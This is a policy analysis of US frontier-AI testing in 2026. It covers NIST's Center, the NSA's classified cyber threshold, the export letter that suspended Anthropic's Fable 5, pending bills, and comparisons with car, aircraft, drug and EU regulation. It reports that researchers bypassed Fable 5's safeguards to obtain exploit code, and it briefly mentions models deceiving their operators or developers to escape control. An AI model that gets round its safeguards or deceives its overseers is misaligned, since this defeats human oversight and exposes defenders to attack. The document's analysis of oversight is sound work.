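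Small companies also need to plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House the week before the framework was announced to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models. A start-up with 20 employees is unlikely to get that meeting. If it spends $2 million a month and learns the week before release that officials would like 30 days to test its model, it has to find another $2 million or decline the request. With six months' notice, it could have budgeted for the delay.

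### Publishing part of a test

The government could publish its method and keep the test items secret, as NIST does in its testing service. Developers would know which skills the test covers, what tools and computing budget the model gets, and how the testers score it. The government could also publish old tasks for practice, though some would have to stay secret because the flaws in them would still be dangerous. Replacing 50 tasks a year would take 100 working days if each takes an expert two days, which a large agency could manage.

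Banks have had a similar dispute with the Federal Reserve, whose annual stress tests help determine how much capital large banks must hold. The Fed kept many details of its models secret, partly so that banks wouldn't all copy them. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and take comments on them.

A public method doesn't help a developer that can't find out the threshold. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a lower score as a floor and exempting any model that scores below it. If the secret threshold were 60, for example, officials might set the floor at 35 on the practice tasks. A start-up whose model scored 15 could plan its release without asking anyone, and a foreign government would learn only that the threshold was above 35. Companies whose models scored between 35 and 60 still wouldn't know whether they were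 covered, and some developers might train their models to score 34. Other models could score below the floor because their developers had put too little effort into elicitation, so officials would have to check some of the scores.

Publishing only summary results would have fewer drawbacks. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes compared the model's 32 per cent on ExploitBench with an average for the top American models, which they didn't name. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the average as 76.2 per cent. This was enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind. But two American models that scored 76 each would have the same average as one that scored 60 and one that scored 92, and a defender would want to know about the 92. Readers also can't check a summary for mistakes. However, if officials published results for named American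 models without the developers' consent, some developers might stop volunteering.

The reasons for a decision are the easiest part to share selectively. Officials could give each developer a short written explanation and publish a version without the secrets. The Cato Institute (2026) criticizes the framework for keeping the reasoning behind its outcomes from the public, and even one page per model would address some of that criticism. Writing the explanations would take staff time, and a careless sentence could reveal the threshold. The public would also have to trust that the withheld parts supported the decision.

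The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, published on 9 October, would leave the benchmark classified and have the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. Outside organizations run these laboratories for the government under long-term contracts. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, for example, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

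The Federation accepts that this would take time and money but considers both manageable. That is plausible if the assessors mostly check the benchmark, which they could do before a developer submits anything. Checking every model would be harder to fit in. If an assessor needed ten days of a 30-day review, the agencies would have 20 left for their own tests and any repairs.

These laboratories are independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. They might hesitate to tell such an important customer that its test was wrong. Their assessment would give a small developer better grounds to trust the threshold, but the developer still wouldn't know what it was, because the findings would presumably stay classified.

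The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what the organizations do. This would cost little and reveal much less than a list of names. A regional electricity company could see whether it qualified for early access and what it had to change if it didn't. But a rejected company would struggle to tell whether the criteria had been applied consistently, because it couldn't compare itself with the accepted companies while their names stayed secret. An inspector with access to both lists could check a sample of the decisions, though the Federation's two main recommendations don't assign anyone to do this.

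## What legal authority stands behind the tests

NIST cannot make a developer hand over a model, fine it for refusing, or stop a release. Other parts of the government have stronger powers. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, used one of these powers to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for at least two weeks.

### What NIST's statutes allow

NIST's general powers come from 15 U.S.C. 272, which lets it do research, keep the national standards of measurement, help industry develop technology, and enter into contracts and cooperative research agreements. Congress added a section on AI, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, in January 2021. Under that section, NIST supports technical standards for trustworthy AI, works on a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks, and helps develop ways to test for bias. It may also set up testbeds where researchers can look for the conditions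 that make a system fail.

Another statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, covers research agreements between federal laboratories and companies. The laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but not money, and it may not disclose trade secrets the company gives it. It can also keep some results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. These terms would suit tests of unreleased models, but outsiders can't check whether the government's private agreements with developers rest on this statute. Partnerships can also produce new tests. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

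None of these statutes lets NIST demand an AI model, question a witness or punish a refusal. Congress has given NIST such powers for other work. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 (15 U.S.C. 7301 and following), NIST investigators can enter the site of a building collapse and subpoena witnesses and records, but NIST can only recommend changes to building codes.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

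An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. It can't put a new duty on private companies unless the president already has the power to impose one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the president's general authority but no particular statute for the review of models.

Section 3 puts the Departments of the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls War) and Homeland Security in charge. Defense acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA. The departments must consult several White House officials and the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST.

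Under section 3(a), these departments develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the "determination". It is slightly unclear whether that means the threshold, the status of each model, or both, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the NSA as a gatekeeper. Before deciding, the NSA director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defense officials. NIST, which isn't on that list, can advise on how the process should work but has no formal say in which models count as covered.

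Section 3(b) describes the unpublished voluntary framework. A developer can offer a covered model for review, ask whether a model still in development is covered, and help choose the trusted partners. The government can review a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that gave the government 30 days and the partners another 20 would delay the public release by 50 days.

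Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under them. Section 5 also gives developers no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer couldn't sue officials for keeping its model longer than the 30-day limit.

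The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

Companies can decline the review without penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that those that do may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or want to become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could also turn the review into a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects from a reasonable company. If someone later used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the model's developer had skipped a review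 that its competitors went through.

### Several offices, no single answer

The Center leads unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the NSA uses a classified test of cyber capabilities alone to decide which models are covered. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered. The NSA also has its own AI center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026), which contributed to the guidance on AI incidents that the Center published in October. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the NSA's center a role in working with industry to secure data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this role could include joint testing.

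There are good reasons for the split. The NSA knows how states attack computer networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. A foreign company may be willing to share an unreleased model with a measurement laboratory but not with an intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray warns that the company's government may object too.

A developer with one new model may therefore have four questions for different offices:

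| Question | Who can answer | What the answer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model make biological or chemical weapons easier to build? | The Center, with expert agencies | Nothing in law, though the developer can act on it |
| Is it a covered frontier model? | The NSA's director | Whether the voluntary 30-day review applies |
| Does foreign access need a licence? | The Commerce Department's export control bureau | Whether foreigners may lawfully use it |
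| Will federal agencies buy it? | The purchasing agencies | Whether the developer can sell to them |

A developer doesn't legally need anyone's approval before releasing a model. It wants an assurance that nobody will force it to withdraw the model a week later, but no office can give one because no office's answer binds the others. Although the Center and the export control bureau belong to the same department, a good result from the Center doesn't prevent the bureau from requiring a licence.

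### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The American government, UK AISI and private testers had spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the American government learned of their report.

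On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Department of Commerce, signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The department can send such a letter without first asking for public comments, which it would normally do for a new rule. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

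On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The public had been without the model for 19 days.

The letter gave two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

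Both grounds are open to challenge. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet the letter applied to Canadians too.

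The government also has a case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that information could include a model's advice on cyberattacks. This argument supports a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all foreign use. The wider ban would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers.

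An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The end of the controls probably removed much of the reason for the suit, so the courts may never decide whether the department had the power it used. Courts also have limited room to review export decisions, because Congress exempted those decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency (50 U.S.C. 4821). Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so a company that thinks such a letter is unlawful still has a strong reason to obey it.

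The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

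A common test would have helped. The Center could have given the same code to Fable 5, with the bypass, and to several models already on the market, allowing each the same budget and number of attempts. If the other models had found and exploited the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to stop an attacker. But one flaw would have been too small a sample to show whether the bypass also gave access to the model's more dangerous abilities.

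Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more innocent coding requests. It also says the Center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Center thought highly of safeguards that its own department had considered too weak to let foreigners use the model without a licence. Both views can be right, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but a good test result settles little without an agreed threshold.

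### GPT-5.6 and informal requests

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected a staggered release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

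The Center then ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The official was probably right about the law, since no one has pointed to a statute that would have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 in June. But the official also told Axios that the June order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates section 3(c). Commerce required a licence from Anthropic ten days after the president signed that order. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with a similar letter, but its managers almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic. GovCon Wire quotes Lutnick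 as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which also made the process sound less voluntary.

### How voluntary the system is

No developer is publicly known to have been penalized for refusing a test. The pressure comes from powers that officials can use whether or not a developer has cooperated. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years when it received the letter.

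Pressure can also make a company offer more cooperation. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated agencies wider early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised staff to work with the government's testers and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic had good reasons to want better tests. Still, it made the promises at the end of a dispute that had deprived it of its newest product for almost three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

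Purchasing gives officials another way to apply pressure. In February 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. A designation like this can cost a company more than its direct sales, because defense contractors may stop using its products too. Rozenshtein considers this one legally dubious, and in June Anthropic was still fighting it in court. The government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar cyber capabilities, so some observers suspected that the June letter was part of the same dispute, though this is unproven.

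These powers work best against American companies with closed models. Federal purchasing decisions have less effect on a company with no federal customers. Export rules generally don't apply to technology that someone has already published, so they are of little use once a developer has released a model's weights. They also can't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from releasing a model in China.

The episodes with Anthropic and OpenAI happened in June and early July, before officials had finished the framework. Officials may have handled later releases more predictably, but the legal position is the same. The framework can describe how a voluntary review works, but the Commerce Department still has the power to send another letter.

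### The House bill

The Center has no statute of its own. A Commerce Secretary created it, and another changed its name and mission with a press statement. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would put it into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it a week later, 29 to 0.

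The revised text that the committee adopted, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let it:

- make voluntary agreements with developers for classified as well as unclassified evaluations;
- test American models and those of foreign adversaries for threats to national or economic security;
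- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them;
- take part in White House discussions of AI policy and send its findings directly to the National Security Council.

The committee also added work on standards for agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research.

The bill expressly gives the Center's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also protects the information developers share. The Center couldn't publish it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This should make developers more willing to disclose a model's faults. But if a company told the Center about a dangerous flaw and then declined to fix it, a regulator would need other evidence to act. The bill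 is less clear about the Center's own findings, because it protects information a company provides, and a test result arguably isn't that. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte sees the Center's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. Those agencies could use the Center's methods but might have to rerun the tests themselves.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Center up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts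 hired under special pay rules.

A statute would make the Center harder to abolish, because a Commerce Secretary couldn't close a body that Congress had ordered the department to maintain. That protection would end after five years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also require annual reports to Congress and, within 180 days, a public definition of the AI systems the Center covers. That definition would tell developers more than they can learn about the NSA's threshold. But under the bill the director "may" publish evaluations and would not have to. The director would still work under the Secretary of Commerce, so the White House could probably ask for another pause in publication and get it.

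H.R. 9363 would leave export law and Executive Order 14409 as they are, so the department could still have sent its June letter to Anthropic if the bill had been in force. The bill's ban on regulatory use probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because it protects only what companies give the Center's director, and the department acted on a report by Amazon's researchers that had reached other officials. Anthropic had asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" before the government blocks a model. The bill would provide more of the technical facts but wouldn't create such a process.

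AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, listed no action after the committee vote as of mid-November. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would also create a center at NIST for mostly voluntary work, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless members pass them first, alone or as part of a larger bill. If they lapse, sponsors would have to start again in a Congress with a Democratic majority, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026). The unanimous committee vote on the first bill suggests that a new version would find support in both parties, though that support may not last once members have to agree on funding.

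## How testing standards differ from licensing

Several arrangements are stronger than a testing standard but weaker than a licence, and most current proposals in Congress are of this kind. These arrangements differ mainly in who has to prove what and what happens to a model if officials do nothing.

### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model. The government thinks a model is too dangerous for general release if it can solve more than half of hacking tasks of a certain kind. On a test with 100 such tasks, the model solves 55. The margin of error is about 10 points, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 45 and 65 per cent. The developer says its safeguards would keep ordinary customers from using this ability.

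If the government has only published a voluntary testing method, a test result has no legal consequence. The developer doesn't have to prove anything, and it decides whether to run the test, publish the score and release the model.

In a voluntary test, the Center runs the tasks and tells the developer what it found. The developer still decides what to do, but an outsider now knows about any problems. Officials can also press companies to act without a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, though Congress has passed no law requiring it.

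A government can also make a test a condition of something the developer wants. A purchasing agency could refuse any model unless the developer shows that its true success rate is below 50 per cent. This developer can't show that, so it loses the contract but may still sell to everyone else. Legal protection works in a similar way. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they can prove they reasonably followed a recognized security framework, such as NIST's. Under a similar law for AI, the developer could release its model without the protection. A hospital that suffered an attack would still have to prove in court that the developer was at fault.

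Under a duty to test and report, the developer must run the test and send the government the result. The developer may release the model the next day even if the result is bad, but hiding the result is unlawful. A regulator only has to prove that the developer skipped the test or misreported the result, which is much easier than proving that the model is dangerous.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a tougher version of this duty in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's ban applies to developers who don't take part in the testing program, so a developer could take part, score very badly and still release its model. The bill's stated purpose was to give Congress data for later rules. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill more strictly, as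 keeping systems off the market until they met safety criteria.

If the government has the power to block a release, the developer may release the model unless an official or a judge stops it, and the government must make the case for stopping it. Whether that case succeeds can depend on the standard of proof. Without other evidence, the odds are about five to one that the model's true success rate is above 50 per cent. Those odds would probably be enough if the law required the danger to be more likely than not, but not if it required near certainty.

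Anthropic's draft bill would let officials block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A score of 55 wouldn't establish such a risk. Officials would also need evidence that someone could get past the safeguards and was likely to do serious harm soon. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department didn't have to meet any such test when it sent Anthropic an export letter in June.

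Under a licence, releasing a model is unlawful until an official approves it. The developer has to show either that the model's true success rate is below 50 per cent or that its safeguards will hold. If the model scored 55 per cent, the developer can't show the first, so it has to show the second. If the agency is short of staff and never reads the application, the model stays off the market, whereas if the agency only had a power to block release, the model could go on sale.

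### Cars, aircraft and drugs

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes binding safety standards, and the maker attaches a label to each car certifying that it meets them. No official approves the car before it goes on sale. The agency buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall if it finds they don't comply. It also crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings, which only inform buyers. A maker may lawfully sell a one-star car if it meets the standards.

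The law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. In 1972 a federal appeals court delayed a requirement for automatic crash protection because the agency had not described the test dummy precisely enough for different carmakers to get the same results. A binding AI test could face the same challenge, and a developer's lawyers would cite the nine-point gap between the American and British scores on the same reading test.

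Self-certification works for cars partly because engineers know most of the ways a car can hurt people, and partly because makers can repair cars they have already sold. A closed model is easier to recall than a car because its developer can switch it off for everyone, but nobody can recall open weights. Regulators also learn about cars from thousands of crashes, most of which harm only a few people, but the first serious accident with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be a catastrophe.

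A new airliner needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of its design. The maker and the agency agree on which rules apply, and the maker must prove that the design meets each one by agreed methods, such as calculation, laboratory tests or test flights. The chance of a failure that would destroy the aircraft should be as low as about one in a billion per hour of flight.

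When an aircraft design is too new for the existing rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for it. An AI regulator would probably have to do this often, and it is difficult to get right. The FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, but in 2013 it had to ground the aircraft for about three months after two batteries overheated. Certification also relies on the maker's honesty. Boeing employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX for the FAA. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that Boeing had kept important facts about its flight control software from the agency.

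The comparison between aircraft and AI fails mainly because engineers can calculate how likely an aircraft part is to fail. They can test the part thousands of times, measure how often it breaks, and work out the chance that its backups break too. Nobody can do this for an AI agent that handles strangers' emails, because there is no complete list of what the emails might contain. An aircraft's design is also largely settled once the agency approves it, and the maker needs further approval for significant changes, whereas an AI developer may change a model's filters every week.

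US drug law lets the Food and Drug Administration block trials and requires its approval for sales. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends its plan to the agency, and may usually start 30 days later unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. To get approval, the company has to provide substantial evidence that the drug works for a stated use, normally from controlled trials, and show that it is safe enough for that use. The agency aims to decide on an ordinary application for a new kind of drug in about a year, but the company has to wait for the decision even if it is late.

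Drug licensing is an imperfect model for AI, partly because a year-long review is slow for a frontier model. A drug trial also measures the outcome that matters, in patients similar to those who will take the drug, at a known dose. An uplift study is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it covers only one of the thousands of things people do with a model. A drug's risks and benefits usually fall on the same person, whereas an AI regulator would have to weigh one company's cheaper software against the safety of a hospital that may never have used the model.

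### The current proposals in Congress

Between early October and early December 2026, members of Congress published four proposals that would make testing compulsory. They had reached these stages by 4 December:

| Proposal | Stage | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell framework | Principles, 7 October | Government and outside testers | Set binding standards; penalties undecided |
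| Revised FRONTIER Act | Revised after its introduction in July | Private verifiers | Block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | Set binding standards and block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Private verifiers | Refuse permission to release |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would still have NIST write the standards but would make them binding. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her six-point framework calls for "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, with independent audits to confirm that developers comply. A committee aide suggested that national security experts should test for biological and nuclear weapons, and that outside testers might be better at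 detecting whether agents deceive their operators. The aide left enforcement to later negotiations but said it could include civil or criminal penalties. The framework would therefore create at least a duty to test, and Congress could make it much stronger.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that, under that version, an independent verification organization would judge whether a very large developer's safety plan was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. The Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

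In a plan of this kind, the company could commit, for example, to adding extra safeguards before it releases any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. The imagined model with a score of 55 would then need them. If the plan set the limit at 70, the verifier would have to decide whether that was adequate. Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it still has no binding federal safety standards.

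One good argument for relying on private verifiers is that they can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, as saying that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". But a developer that chooses its own verifier may look for a lenient one, so the government would have to supervise the verifiers closely.

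Hashim and colleagues write that under the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the proposal includes civil penalties, due process, and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers. Like car safety law, the proposal combines binding standards with a power to stop a product, but government staff would do much of the testing before release. The proposal doesn't create a licence if a developer may go ahead unless the Secretary blocks the model.

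Licensing power would change the Center's work a great deal. The Center could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The House Science Committee's bill, by contrast, expressly denies the Center any regulatory power. Developers might share less with a Center that could punish them, but they couldn't refuse to be tested.

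Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for a developer to release several new models. But the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the four that clearly creates a licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside all the companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That fairly describes how OpenAI had to wait to release GPT-5.6, but the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

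In several of these proposals, "license" refers to the testers. The Center would license private verifiers, much as a state licenses accountants, and the verifiers would check the developers. A developer could use a licensed verifier and still release its model without government approval.

The four proposals have little time left in this Congress. Cantwell's framework could shape her return as committee chair if Democrats win the Senate, according to Roll Call. But in March the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The president has since become more worried about frontier models but could still veto a bill.

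### One national standard and the states

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The hardest question in the summer's negotiations was whether a federal law should replace the state laws.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have written the Center into law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, publish a report before each new frontier model, report accidents, and accept audits by licensed verifiers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation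 bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation.

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which lawyers call preemption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, laws on companion chatbots and generally applicable laws would have survived, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois might not have.

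The sponsors argued that AI needed one clear national framework. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country. Even small differences between laws create work for lawyers. Representative Scott Peters praised the July bill, which also preempted state rules, for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

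But only three states had passed such laws, and the laws were similar. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because its preemption was so sweeping. On the right, Representative Chip Roy also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter".

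Replacing the state laws with the June draft would have made reporting stricter for some incidents and looser for others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft counted some incidents as critical even if nobody had yet come to harm, which the state laws did not. But the draft left out one type of incident covered by the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

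States can use a common testing method without federal preemption. California and New York could both tell developers to run NIST's test with the same tasks, budget and number of attempts, and still disagree about what score is acceptable. A developer would run the test once and send the result to both states. Preemption is needed only to make the thresholds and duties the same. Companies have a reasonable case for making those uniform too, but it is separate from the case for comparable results.

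Car law offers a compromise between federal and state regulation. A state may set its own standard for an aspect of a car's performance unless a federal standard already covers it, in which case the state's must be identical. A carmaker that meets every federal standard can still be sued. If Congress used the same rule for AI, state laws would stay in force until federal standards replaced them, however long that took. Lawyers would argue over what counts as the same aspect of performance, which is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a brake.

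Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also objected to preemption in the July FRONTIER Act, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. By December the politics had changed, and none of the three new or revised bills would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Anthropic's draft would still preempt some of those laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants federal law to deal with the "patchwork", so preemption may return in exchange for Republican votes.

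### Binding duties in the European Union

The European Union regulates frontier models without requiring a general licence. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties, while providers of models with "systemic risk" have further ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the July FRONTIER Act. The provider can argue that its model doesn't present such risks.

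The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by its release. A provider that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies.

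The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Officials can demand documents, test a model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, and ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

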